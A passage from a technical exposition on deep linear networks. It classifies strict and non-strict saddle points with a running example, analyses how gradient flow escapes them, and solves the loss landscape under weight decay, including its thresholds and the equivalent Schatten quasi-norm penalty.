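1. Compute the rank $r$ of the end-to-end map. If it equals the bottleneck width, the point is a global minimum when $S$ contains the $r$ strongest modes, and a strict saddle otherwise.
2. If $r$ is below the bottleneck width, the point is a saddle. It is strict if $S$ is not the set of the $r$ strongest modes.
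3. If $S$ is that set, compute the ranks of the complementary blocks for every pair of layers. The saddle is non-strict if all pairs are tightened, and strict if even one is not.

If $S$ leaves out a mode stronger than one it contains, rotating the weaker mode's output direction towards the stronger mode's lowers the loss at second order, as it does for maps of maximum rank. This rotation changes only the columns $U_S$ in the first and last layers, so it works for every factorisation. Wendin and Altafini give a short proof of this step using the same two layers.

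If the map already keeps the strongest modes, it is the best map of its rank, so the loss can fall only if the rank grows. If a pair is not tightened, Achour and colleagues change only those two layers and scale one of the changes by $\beta$. The coefficient becomes $c_2=a\beta^2+c\beta$ with $a\ge0$ and $c\ne0$, which is negative for a small $\beta$ with the opposite sign to $c$. If all pairs are tightened, they rewrite $c_2$ as a sum of squares.

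It is often enough to check whether three layers have rank $r$. If they do, the point is tightened, because changing any two layers leaves at least one of the three unchanged, and the block containing that layer has rank $r$. All layers of a balanced stationary point have rank $r$, so with three or more layers, a balanced saddle that keeps the strongest modes is always non-strict.

### The saddle points of the running example

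In the running example $\Sigma_{XY}=T$. The points that compute $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ are strict saddles whatever their layers, since they keep the weaker mode. For $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ we need the rank test. The two factorisations found earlier, the balanced point A and the point B with $W_2=I$, have these ranks:

| Pair of layers | Complementary blocks | Ranks at A | Ranks at B |
|---|---|---|---|
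| $W_2,W_1$ | $I$ and $TW_3$ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| $W_3,W_2$ | $I$ and $W_1T$ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| $W_3,W_1$ | $W_2$ and $T$ | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Point A is tightened and therefore non-strict. Point B fails on the pair $W_3,W_1$, and this also tells us which layers to move. Raising the lower right entries of $W_3$ and $W_1$ from 0 to $t$ gives the map $\mathrm{diag}(2,t^2)$ and the loss

$$(t^2-1)^2=1-2t^2+t^4 ,$$

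which falls at second order.

At point A the lower right entries of all three layers are zero. If we raise them to $a$, $b$ and $c$, the loss is $(1-abc)^2$, so it falls only when all three have moved, and only at third order. To rule out a downward curvature elsewhere we have to look at the other entries too. Let $\alpha=2^{1/3}$, let $x$ be the sum of the upper left entries of $V_1,V_2,V_3$, let $p$ be the lower left entry of $V_3$ and $q$ the upper right entry of $V_1$. The remaining entries drop out, and

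$$c_2=\alpha^4(x^2+p^2+q^2)-2\alpha pq=\alpha^4x^2+\alpha(p-q)^2+\alpha(p^2+q^2)\ge0 ,$$

because $\alpha^4=2\alpha$. The Hessian has three positive eigenvalues and nine zeros.

The same calculation shows why it matters which mode the network has kept. If all three layers are $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, the missing mode is the stronger one, and with $p$ and $q$ now the upper right entry of $V_3$ and the lower left entry of $V_1$,

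$$c_2=x^2+p^2+q^2-4pq ,$$

which is $-2$ at $x=0$, $p=q=1$. This descent needs off-diagonal entries. If all the weights start out diagonal, gradient flow keeps them diagonal, and along such paths the loss falls only at third order. Wendin and Altafini point out that a strict saddle can behave like a non-strict one in this way, but only on a set of weights of measure zero.

In the example, the zero map has $r=0$, so a block has rank $r$ only if it is zero. The conditions on the three pairs then require $W_3=0$, $W_1=0$ and $W_2=0$, which leaves only the origin. For $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, the same conditions require every layer to have rank 1.

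| Loss | Map | Dimension of the stationary points | Non-strict saddles among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0$ | 6 | the origin only |
| 4 | $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ | 7 | none |
| 1 | $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ | 7 | a set of dimension 6 |
| 0 | $T$ | 8 | none, all are global minima |

Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones in general, because the rank test imposes a condition on every pair of layers.

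### Two layers against three

A two-layer network has only one pair, whose blocks are the identity on the hidden layer and $\Sigma_{XY}$. Both blocks have rank at least the bottleneck width, so no saddle of rank below that width is tightened, and all saddles are strict. We can also prove this without the rank test.

Take a stationary point with $L=2$ that keeps $r$ modes, with $r$ below the bottleneck width. A change of basis in the hidden layer does not affect whether a saddle is strict, so we may use the basis in which the first $r$ hidden units carry the kept modes. The hidden layer has at least one more unit, and the equations for two layers force $W_2$ to ignore it. Let $z^\top$ be that unit's row in $W_1$, and let $u_i$ be an output direction that the map misses. Connect the unit to $u_i$ with weight $t$, and add $t\beta\,u_i^\top\hat W$ to its row, where $\hat W$ is the least-squares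 map. The new end-to-end map is

$$W+t\,u_iz^\top+t^2\beta\,u_iu_i^\top\hat W ,$$

and the coefficient of $t^2$ in the loss is

$$\lVert z^\top X\rVert^2-2\beta\lambda_i .$$

Since $\lambda_i>0$, a large enough $\beta$ makes the curvature negative. If $r$ equals the bottleneck width, every saddle omits a mode stronger than one it includes, and rotating the weaker mode towards the stronger one lowers the loss.

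From three layers on, the origin is non-strict. If we set every layer to $tV_l$, the loss is

$$\lVert Y\rVert^2-2t^L\langle V_L\cdots V_1X,\,Y\rangle+t^{2L}\lVert V_L\cdots V_1X\rVert^2 .$$

Along the line $W_l=tV_l$, the loss has no $t^2$ term when $L\ge3$, so the Hessian at the origin is zero. The origin is still a saddle if $\Sigma_{XY}\neq0$, because some choice of the $V_l$ makes the coefficient of $t^L$ negative, and flipping the sign of one layer makes it positive. When $L=2$, this term is second order, so the loss has downhill curvature at the origin.

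Some papers measure depth by hidden layers and others by weight matrices, so their results can seem to contradict each other. "All saddles are strict with one hidden layer" and "non-strict saddles exist from depth three on" are compatible, because depth three in the second statement means three weight matrices. A network with two hidden layers has three weight matrices, so it already has non-strict saddles.

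### How much longer the escape takes

In the running example, gradient flow also takes much longer to leave A than B. If the lower right entries of $W_1$ and $W_3$ start at a small $\varepsilon$ near B, each grows at a rate of about twice the other's value, so both grow like $\varepsilon e^{2t}$ and reach order 1 after about $\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If all three lower right entries start at $\varepsilon$ near A, each grows at a rate of about twice the product of the other two. The solution is $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon t)$, which reaches order 1 after about $1/(2\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the times near B and A are 2.3 and 50, and for $\varepsilon=0.001$ they are 3.5 and 500. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds the same logarithmic and power-law delays in networks with smooth nonlinearities, where the number of layers that suppress the signal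 replaces the depth.

Achour and colleagues measured the difference with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Their network had five weight matrices, with 10 inputs, four hidden layers of width 10 and 4 outputs. The data were 100 random inputs paired with independent random outputs. Each run started at a saddle that keeps the two strongest modes, with Gaussian noise of about 10% of each layer's norm added to the weights. In half of the 20,000 runs, the saddle's three middle weight matrices were identity matrices, which makes it strict. In the other half they had rank 2, which makes it non-strict. The escape epoch was the first epoch at which the loss had fallen by more than $\lambda_3/2$, half the reduction that learning the third mode would give.

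Adam left the strict saddles quickly but typically needed many more epochs to leave the non-strict ones. The loss was nearly constant during those epochs, and Achour and colleagues warn that one could easily mistake such a plateau for a global minimum. The runs started next to a saddle by design, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training comes close to one.

Whether training encounters non-strict saddles depends on the starting weights. Gradient flow from balanced weights keeps them balanced, so with three or more layers every saddle it approaches that keeps the strongest modes is non-strict. By contrast, Du and Hu proved in 2019 that gradient descent on a wide enough network, from a common random initialisation, reaches a global minimum in polynomial time. In their proof, the product of all layers after the first keeps full rank throughout training. Achour and colleagues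 observe that the pair $W_L,W_1$ then cannot be tightened at a saddle of lower rank, so gradient descent encounters no non-strict saddles on the way.

### What is proved about avoiding non-strict saddles

Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learning deep linear neural networks* that gradient flow always converges to a stationary point if $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible. For almost every starting point, the limit is the best map of some rank $k$. With two layers, this limit is a global minimum. With more layers, the theorem allows any $k$ from 0 to the bottleneck width, because a non-strict saddle is always the best map of its rank. In the running example, the theorem rules out the loss 4 but leaves 5, 1 and 0 possible.

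We can also rule out 5. Gradient flow conserves certain differences between neighbouring layers. These differences are all zero at the origin, so only balanced weights can converge to it, and the set of balanced weights has measure zero. This argument works at every depth, but it does not extend to the non-strict saddles at loss 1, because they include unbalanced points where the conserved differences take many different values.

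*Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) gives a more general method. It keeps only the lowest-order terms of the loss near a saddle, which form a polynomial of some degree $k$, and writes the displacement as a distance $\rho$ times a unit vector $u$. The loss then changes by $\rho^kp(u)$, where $p$ is the polynomial restricted to the unit sphere. After a rescaling of time, $u$ approximately follows the gradient flow of $p$ on the sphere, and the distance shrinks only while $p(u)$ is positive. To reach the saddle, a path must therefore settle in a direction $u$ where $p$ is stationary and not negative. The saddle is weakly strict if, at every such $u$, $p$ curves downward along some direction on the sphere, so that almost no path settles there. It is tamed if the stationary directions are isolated. For saddles with both properties, the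 paper proves that the starting points from which gradient flow converges to one of them have measure zero.

Their example is $\tfrac12(xyz-1)^2$, the loss of a network with three layers of one unit each. At the origin, $p=-xyz$. On the sphere, $p$ has 14 stationary points: four minima, four maxima and six saddles, one at each end of the three axes. At the maxima and saddles, $p$ is nonnegative and curves downward in at least one direction, so the origin is weakly strict and tamed.

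With wider hidden layers, the origin is no longer tamed, because rotating the basis of a hidden layer changes neither $p$ nor the length of $u$, so the stationary directions form continuous families. The blow-up paper conjectures that the theorem holds without the tameness condition. It also states that the origin of any deep linear network is weakly strict if $\Sigma_{XY}\ne0$, which is true of the running example but not of all deeper networks. The proof of this statement shows that the curvatures of $p$ add up to at most zero wherever $p$ is not negative, so at least one is negative unless they are all zero. This exception occurs with four layers of one unit, where $p=-wxyz$ and the curvatures are all zero at $(1,0,0,0)$.

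Even a proof of the conjecture would not cover point A, because A is not weakly strict. The Hessian at A is not zero, so $p$ is the quadratic form $c_2$, whose minimum on the sphere is 0. Where $p$ reaches this minimum, it has no downward curvature. Chitour et al. and Bah et al. conjecture that almost every starting point leads to a global minimum at any depth. For the running example, it remains to show that gradient flow from a random start almost never ends at loss 1.

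## Solving the network with weight decay

With whitened inputs, target $T$ and weight decay, the loss becomes

$$F(W_1,\dots,W_L)=\lVert W_L\cdots W_1-T\rVert^2+\sum_{l=1}^L\lambda_l\lVert W_l\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda_l>0 .$$

With weight decay, two factorisations of the same map can have different losses, so we can't find the maps first and then the layers. We have to solve for all the layers at once, which is easier than solving the problem without the penalty. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) give every stationary point explicitly, for any depth, any layer widths and any target, in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. Their earlier formula excluded narrow hidden layers.

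We only need to consider equal penalties. Let $\mu=(\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_L)^{1/L}$ and replace each $W_l$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_l/\mu}\,W_l$. These factors multiply to 1, so the end-to-end map stays the same, and the penalty becomes $\mu\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert^2$. This requires every $\lambda_l$ to be positive. If we penalise only $W_1$ in the running example, the weights $W_1=\varepsilon T$ and $W_2=W_3=\varepsilon^{-1/2}I$ fit the target perfectly with a penalty of $5\lambda_1\varepsilon^2$. The loss approaches zero as $\varepsilon\to0$, but no weights attain it, so there is no global minimum.

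### Every stationary point is balanced

With $E=W-T$, the gradient equations are

$$W_{L:l+1}^\top\,E\,W_{l-1:1}^\top+\mu W_l=0,\qquad l=1,\dots,L.$$

Multiply the equation for layer $l$ on the right by $W_l^\top$, and the equation for layer $l+1$ on the left by $W_{l+1}^\top$. The terms with $E$ are then both equal to $W_{L:l+1}^\top E\,W_{l:1}^\top$. Subtracting leaves

$$\mu\,\bigl(W_lW_l^\top-W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}\bigr)=0 ,$$

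so the weights are balanced. Without the penalty the same subtraction gives $0=0$, which is why unbalanced stationary points such as B exist there. With the penalty, B is no longer stationary.

The penalty also drives the layers towards balance. It shrinks each layer at the rate $2\mu$, so the differences $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$, which stay constant without weight decay, shrink like $e^{-4\mu t}$.

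### One equation for each mode

Because the weights are balanced, we can write

$$W_l=\sum_i w_i\,q_i^{(l)}q_i^{(l-1)\top},\qquad W=\sum_i w_i^L\,u_iv_i^\top ,$$

where $v_i=q_i^{(0)}$, $u_i=q_i^{(L)}$, and the $q_i^{(l)}$ are orthonormal in each layer. What remains is to find the directions $u_i,v_i$ and the strengths $w_i>0$.

Apply the equation for the last layer, $E\,W_{L-1:1}^\top+\mu W_L=0$, to the vector $q_i^{(L-1)}$. The product $W_{L-1:1}^\top$ sends this vector to $w_i^{L-1}v_i$, and $W_L$ sends it to $w_iu_i$. Dividing by $w_i^{L-1}$ gives

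$$E\,v_i=-\mu\,w_i^{2-L}\,u_i .$$

The equation for the first layer gives $E^\top u_i=-\mu\,w_i^{2-L}\,v_i$ in the same way. Since $E=W-T$ and $Wv_i=w_i^Lu_i$, we get

$$T v_i=\bigl(w_i^L+\mu w_i^{2-L}\bigr)u_i,\qquad T^\top u_i=\bigl(w_i^L+\mu w_i^{2-L}\bigr)v_i .$$

So $u_i$ and $v_i$ are a pair of singular vectors of the target, and the bracket is the corresponding singular value $y$. Multiplying by $w^{L-1}$ gives the equation for the strength of a mode in each layer:

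$$w^{2L-1}-y\,w^{L-1}+\mu w=0 .$$

A mode that the network drops has $w=0$, which is also a root for $L\ge2$. Conversely, substituting back shows that we can build a stationary point by choosing a root for each target mode, with no more nonzero roots than the bottleneck width, and any orthonormal vectors in each hidden layer for the modes with nonzero roots.

The only remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the hidden layers. In the running example, this gives a 2-dimensional set of solutions whether the network keeps one mode or both.

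### The roots and their types

For positive $w$ the equation reads $y=w^L+\mu w^{2-L}$. With three or more layers, the right-hand side is large when $w$ is near zero and when $w$ is large, and it has a single lowest point in between. A mode therefore has two positive roots if $y$ is above this lowest value, one if $y$ is equal to it and none if $y$ is below. Chen and colleagues classify the stationary points for $L\ge3$ by these roots:

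- If some mode uses the smaller positive root, or if the network drops a mode stronger than one it keeps, the point is a strict saddle.
- If the network keeps the strongest modes, all at their larger roots, the point is a local minimum. It is a global minimum when every mode, kept or dropped, uses the root with the lowest value of $(w^L-y)^2+L\mu w^2$.
- If the network keeps the strongest modes but some kept mode has only one positive root, the point is a non-strict saddle.

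In the running example, take $\mu=0.42$. The equation for three layers reduces to $w=0$ or $w^4-yw+0.42=0$. The strong mode ($y=2$) has the roots 0, 0.211 and 1.180, and the weak mode ($y=1$) has the roots 0, 0.468 and 0.768. There are nine combinations:

| | Weak mode at 0 | Weak mode at 0.468 | Weak mode at 0.768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mode at 0 | 5.000, local minimum | 5.081, strict saddle | 5.042, strict saddle |
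| Strong mode at 0.211 | 5.019, strict saddle | 5.100, strict saddle | 5.061, strict saddle |
| Strong mode at 1.180 | 2.882, global minimum | 2.963, strict saddle | 2.924, local minimum |

At the global minimum, the network computes $\mathrm{diag}(1.644,\,0)$. It drops the weak mode and fits the strong one at 82% of its strength. Learning the weak mode would reduce the squared error, but it would increase the weight penalty by more.

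The point with loss 5.042 may look like a local minimum, because neither mode can improve by changing its own strength. But the network has learnt the weak mode and dropped the strong one. Put a small number $t$ in the upper right entry of $W_3$ and in the lower left entry of $W_1$. With $w=0.768$, the loss changes by

$$-2w(2-1)\,t^2+w^2t^4 ,$$

which is negative for small $t$. As in the unpenalised network, turning the weak mode's directions towards the strong mode lowers the loss at second order.

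If a target has ten different singular values, each large enough to give two positive roots, and every layer has width at least ten, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ stationary maps. Only 11 are local minima, one for each number of modes kept.

### What happens to the old saddle points

As $\mu$ goes to zero, the three local minima of the running example approach the origin, point A and the balanced global minimum. The origin and A are non-strict saddles of the unpenalised loss. Even arbitrarily small weight decay therefore turns them into local minima. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) describe how, at any depth, the penalty stabilises exactly those balanced saddles that are the best maps of their rank.

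For $L\ge3$, the Hessian of the squared error is zero at the origin, so the Hessian of the regularized loss there comes entirely from the penalty. It equals $2\mu I$, whose eigenvalues are all positive.

Weight decay makes it easier to show that gradient descent avoids non-strict saddles, because they then exist only if $\mu$ takes one of a few exact values, at most one for each distinct singular value of the target. For every other $\mu$, Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, though possibly a bad one. They also show that it converges at a linear rate under a mild condition on the widths.

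The starting point determines which minimum gradient flow reaches. Suppose all three layers in the running example start at $cI$, with $\mu=0.42$. The layers then stay equal and diagonal under gradient flow, and each mode grows if $c$ is above its smaller positive root and shrinks to zero if $c$ is below. From $c=0.2$, both modes shrink to zero and the loss ends at 5. From $c=0.3$, only the strong mode survives, which is the global minimum. From $c=0.5$, both modes survive and the loss ends at 2.924.

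For small $\mu$, the smaller root is about $(\mu/y)^{1/(L-2)}$. With $\mu=0.01$ and $y=1$, it is 0.01 for three layers, 0.1 for four and 0.32 for six. The weights of a deeper network must therefore start larger to avoid decaying to zero.

### Two thresholds

As $\mu$ grows, a mode's nonzero root can first have a higher regularized loss than $w=0$, then disappear at larger $\mu$. We derive both thresholds for $L=3$, where the nonzero roots satisfy $y=w^3+\mu/w$.

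The right-hand side is lowest where $3w^2=\mu/w^2$, that is, at $w^4=\mu/3$. There $\mu/w=3w^3$, so the lowest value is $4w^3=4(\mu/3)^{3/4}$. Positive roots exist as long as $y$ is at least this large, which means

$$\mu\le3\left(\frac y4\right)^{4/3}.$$

This is 0.472 for $y=1$ and 1.191 for $y=2$.

To find when the nonzero root is better than zero, we subtract the loss at zero, $y^2$, from the loss at $w$:

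$$(w^3-y)^2+3\mu w^2-y^2=w^6-2yw^3+3\mu w^2 .$$

At a root, $\mu w^2=yw^3-w^6$, so the difference is $w^3(y-2w^3)$. Keeping the mode is therefore better exactly when the network fits it at more than half its strength. At the tie $w^3=y/2$, and $\mu=w(y-w^3)$ gives

$$\mu=\left(\frac y2\right)^{4/3},$$

which is 0.397 for $y=1$ and 1 for $y=2$. The value $\mu=0.42$ in the example lies between the two thresholds of the weak mode, and the network fits this mode at only 0.453 of its strength when it keeps it.

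| $\mu$ | Modes kept at the global minimum | Other local minima |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.397 | both | strong mode only; none |
| 0.397 to 0.472 | strong mode only | both; none |
| 0.472 to 1 | strong mode only | none |
| 1 to 1.191 | none | strong mode only |
| above 1.191 | none | no others |

(The entry "none" among the other local minima means the zero map.) Above 1.191 the origin is the only stationary point.

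For any depth $L\ge3$, keeping a mode is better when the network fits it at more than the fraction $(L-2)/(L-1)$ of its strength, and this happens for

$$\mu<\frac{(L-2)^{1-2/L}}{(L-1)^{2-2/L}}\;y^{\,2-2/L}.$$

The nonzero root exists until $\mu$ is $4^{1/L}L/4$ times the value above which setting the mode to zero gives a lower regularized loss. This factor is 1.19 for three layers and 2.87 for ten, so the range of $\mu$ in which a nonzero mode is a local minimum but not the global one gets wider with depth.

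With two layers, the factor is 1 and the two thresholds coincide at $\mu=y$. The equation becomes $w(w^2-y+\mu)=0$, so the network fits each mode with strength $w^2=\max(y-\mu,0)$. For example, at $\mu=0.42$, a network with target $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ computes $\mathrm{diag}(1.58,\,0.58)$. Every stationary point of the two-layer network is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

Physicists would call this continuous fading a second-order phase transition and the sudden loss of a mode in deeper networks a first-order one. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) linked such transitions to the curvature of the loss. Ladewig and colleagues then derived the thresholds for many outputs. They compared these with simulations of networks with one and two hidden layers, on a target with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3.

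A first-order transition also makes the result depend on the history of training. If we train the running example with a small $\mu$ and then raise it slowly, the weak mode survives until $\mu=0.472$, although dropping it gives a lower regularized loss once $\mu$ exceeds 0.397. Lowering $\mu$ does not bring the mode back, because zero remains a local minimum for every positive $\mu$. The network stays there unless gradient noise carries it over the barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the gap between the two thresholds to explain why a network can remain at a lower rank even when a higher rank has a lower loss.

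### The equivalent penalty on the end-to-end map

The loss can also be written in terms of the end-to-end map alone. For a single number $z=w_1\cdots w_L$, the sum $w_1^2+\dots+w_L^2$ is smallest when all the factors have the same size, and it is then $L\,|z|^{2/L}$. For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, the corresponding statement is

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=M}\;\sum_{l=1}^L\lVert W_l\rVert^2=L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L},$$

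provided that the hidden layers are wide enough to represent $M$. The sum $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$ is a power of the Schatten-$2/L$ quasi-norm. Training the network with weight decay is therefore equivalent to minimising

$$\lVert M-T\rVert^2+L\mu\sum_i\sigma_i(M)^{2/L}$$

over matrices $M$. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, state this as a theorem about global minima: the end-to-end map of a global minimum of the network minimises this loss, and every minimiser of this loss comes from a global minimum of the network.

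The exponent $2/L$ explains why weight decay leads to low rank in deep networks. Compare $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ with $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, whose singular values have the same sum:

| Depth | $\sum\sigma_i^{2/L}$ for $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ | $\sum\sigma_i^{2/L}$ for $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.15 |

With one layer, the weight decay penalty is smaller when the same total strength is spread over two modes than when it is concentrated in one. With two layers, the penalty is the same in both cases, and with more layers it is smaller when the strength is concentrated. As $L$ grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every positive $\sigma$, so its sum over the modes approaches the rank.

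For $L=2$ the penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. It is convex, and so is the whole loss as a function of $M$. For $L\ge3$ the penalty is not convex. Its slope at $\sigma=0$ is infinite, while the squared error falls at a finite rate as a mode starts to grow, so zero is always a local minimum.

The same penalty lets Chen and colleagues prove that the points they list as local minima really are minima. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots$ be the singular values of the product of any layers, and $y_1\ge y_2\ge\cdots$ those of the target. Then

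$$F\;\ge\;\sum_i\Bigl[(\sigma_i-y_i)^2+L\mu\,\sigma_i^{2/L}\Bigr].$$

The squared error is at least $\sum_i(\sigma_i-y_i)^2$ by Mirsky's inequality, which pairs the singular values of two matrices in order of size. The error equals this bound at a point that keeps the strongest modes. If every mode is also at a minimum of its own term, a small change to the layers changes the $\sigma_i$ only slightly and cannot lower the bound, so it cannot lower $F$ either. The argument fails at the point that keeps only the weak mode, because the inequality pairs the learnt strength 0.453 with the strong mode, which makes the bound lower than the actual loss.

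### Uniqueness and flatness

Kamber and Parhi use the equivalent loss to show that, for every target outside a set of measure zero, all global minima compute the same end-to-end matrix. The exceptions are targets with a singular value exactly at the tie between keeping and dropping a mode. For three layers with $\mu=0.42$, the tie is at $2\mu^{3/4}=1.043$, just above the weak mode of the running example. If the target were $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1.043\ldots)$, the network could keep or drop the second mode with the same regularized loss.

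Repeated singular values don't make the best map ambiguous, because modes with equal singular values get equal strengths, and any rotation among them leaves the map unchanged. But the theorem assumes that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. With a single hidden unit and the target $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, the best map would not be unique, since there would be one for every direction in the plane.

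Every layer therefore has the same norm at all the global minima. In the example, each of the three layers has norm 1.180.

Kamber and Parhi also show that for networks with one unit per layer, all global minima are equally flat. If the minimum is not at zero, the Hessian has $L-1$ eigenvalues equal to $4\mu$, and the remaining one is

$$2L\,w^{2L-2}+4\mu-2L\mu .$$

For $L=3$, $\mu=0.42$ and target 2, the eigenvalues are 1.68, 1.68 and 10.80. At a minimum at zero, all the eigenvalues are $2\mu$. Weight decay removes the large differences in curvature between the global minima of the two-weight loss because it excludes all the unbalanced minima.

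The same is true of wider networks. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, the global minima for almost every target differ only by rotations and reflections that do not change the loss. Such a transformation does not change the eigenvalues of the Hessian, so they are the same at every global minimum. Ladewig and colleagues calculated the whole spectrum. For the running example at $\mu=0.42$, their formulas give the following twelve eigenvalues:

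| Eigenvalue | How many | Change of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10.80 | 1 | strengthens or weakens the kept mode |
| 7.08 and 2.36 | 1 each | turns the kept mode towards or away from the missing one |
| $4\mu=1.68$ | 4 | makes the layers unbalanced |
| $2\mu=0.84$ | 3 | starts the missing mode in one layer only |
| 0 | 2 | rotates a hidden layer |

The eigenvalue 2.36 is $2w(y_{\text{kept}}-y_{\text{missing}})$ with $w=1.180$. It would be negative if the missing mode were stronger than the kept one.

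The eigenvalues add up to 29.5. Kamber and Parhi prove a lower bound on this sum and leave open whether a flat minimum can attain it. In the running example the bound is 21.7, and no global minimum attains it because the sum is 29.5 at all of them.

### The collapse to zero

If the penalty is large enough, the best network outputs zero for every input. Kamber and Parhi derive the critical value. For three layers it is $\mu=(y_1/2)^{4/3}$, where $y_1$ is the largest singular value of the target, which is the threshold for keeping the strongest mode. (Their formula looks different because they divide the penalty by the depth, so their regularisation parameter is $L\mu$.)

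The critical penalty was tested by gradient descent, with three layers on a random 25×30 target and four layers on a random 50×50 target. After 5,000 steps, the norm of the learnt map was zero whenever the penalty was above the critical value. Each penalty required a search over many training settings for the best run, since gradient descent may end in a bad minimum. The threshold describes the global minimum and does not predict the result of a single run. In the running example, the zero map is the global minimum from $\mu=1$ on, but a network that has already learnt the strong mode can keep it until $\mu=1.191$, and one that starts with small weights can collapse at $\mu=0.42$.

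### One output and inputs that are not whitened

With weight decay we can no longer absorb the inputs into the first layer, because replacing $W_1$ by $W_1\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}$ changes its norm and therefore its penalty. Kamber and Parhi say that training a deep linear network is equivalent to matrix factorisation whenever the input covariance has full rank. This is true for the unpenalised loss, but with weight decay the equivalence requires whitened inputs, up to a common scale.

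Part of the solution still holds when the inputs are not whitened. The balance argument did not use whitening, and the equations $Ev_i=-\mu w_i^{2-L}u_i$ and $E^\top u_i=-\mu w_i^{2-L}v_i$ hold for any inputs, with $E=W\Sigma_{XX}-\Sigma_{YX}$. The kept modes are therefore singular vectors of $E$, the remaining correlation between errors and inputs. With whitened inputs, this makes them singular vectors of the target too. Without whitening, $W\Sigma_{XX}v_i$ is generally a mixture of all the kept modes, so the equations for different modes no longer separate.

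A network with a single output has only one mode, so this difficulty does not arise. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) solves this case for any input covariance. The solution also covers networks with random noise in the hidden layers, where each hidden unit's value is multiplied by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. One example is dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

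Take two layers, equal penalties $\mu$ and $d_1$ hidden units, and let $A=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ and $g=\mathbb E[xy]$ be averages over the data, where $y$ now stands for the desired output. If $\lVert g\rVert\le\mu$, the global minimum is at zero. Otherwise the end-to-end map at the global minimum is

$$W=g^\top\left[\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{d_1}\Bigr)A+\frac{\mu}{c}\,I\right]^{-1},$$

where the positive number $c$ is the squared norm of the second layer. Balance fixes $c$ through the equation

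$$\left\lVert\left[c\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{d_1}\Bigr)A+\mu I\right]^{-1}g\right\rVert=1 .$$

This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the map. The penalty is $\mu/c$, which depends on the solution itself. The noise has the same effect on the map as larger inputs. It also makes all hidden units contribute equally to the map, up to their signs, so the minima are isolated points rather than a continuous family.

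For a numerical example, let the desired output be $x_1+x_2$, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with mean squares 1 and 9. Then $A=\mathrm{diag}(1,9)$ and $g=(1,9)$. Without noise and with $\mu=1$, the equation gives $c=1.037$, and the network computes

$$0.509\,x_1+0.903\,x_2 .$$

Weight decay shrinks the coefficient of the small input much more than that of the large one. As $\mu$ grows from 0 to $\lVert g\rVert=9.06$, where the network collapses, the ratio of the small input's coefficient to the large input's falls from 1:1 to 1:9. With whitened inputs, the penalty would change only the length of the map, not its direction.

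For deeper networks, Ziyin and colleagues find the same form, with all the layers known up to one scalar. This scalar is a root of a high-degree polynomial with no general solution formula. They cannot give exact conditions for a nonzero root to exist or to be the global minimum, but they give bounds that use the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $A$. If the inputs are whitened and there is no noise, their bounds for three layers reduce to the two thresholds derived above, with $\lVert g\rVert$ as the strength of the mode.

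Noise can make a deep network much harder to train. In the limit of many layers, each additional layer multiplies the value of $\lVert g\rVert^2$ needed for a nonzero solution by $1+\sigma^2/d$, where $d$ is the width of the hidden layers. Dropping half of the units at random gives $\sigma^2=1$, so the factor is 1.25 per layer at width 4, or about 9 over ten layers, and 1.01 per layer at width 100. Ziyin and colleagues recommend reducing the weight decay as networks get deeper.

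They also prove that the origin is a local minimum for any data once there are at least two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the origin is either a saddle point or the global minimum. They warn that if the correlation $\lVert g\rVert$ between inputs and outputs is weak, common random initialisations may start a deep network in the region from which gradient descent collapses to zero. These initialisations do not take into account the desired outputs, which affect the size of this region.

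### Many outputs and general inputs

Ladewig and colleagues extend the solution for many outputs to inputs that are not whitened, on one condition. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{XX}$ have to be the input directions of the modes of $\Sigma_{YX}$. Let $\kappa$ be the eigenvalue and $\eta$ the singular value that belong to the same input direction. Each mode again has its own loss,

$$\kappa\,w^{2L}-2\eta\,w^L+L\mu w^2 ,$$

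up to a constant. For $L\ge2$, keeping the mode is better than dropping it when $\mu$ is below a threshold proportional to

$$\frac{\eta^{\,2-2/L}}{\kappa^{\,1-2/L}} .$$

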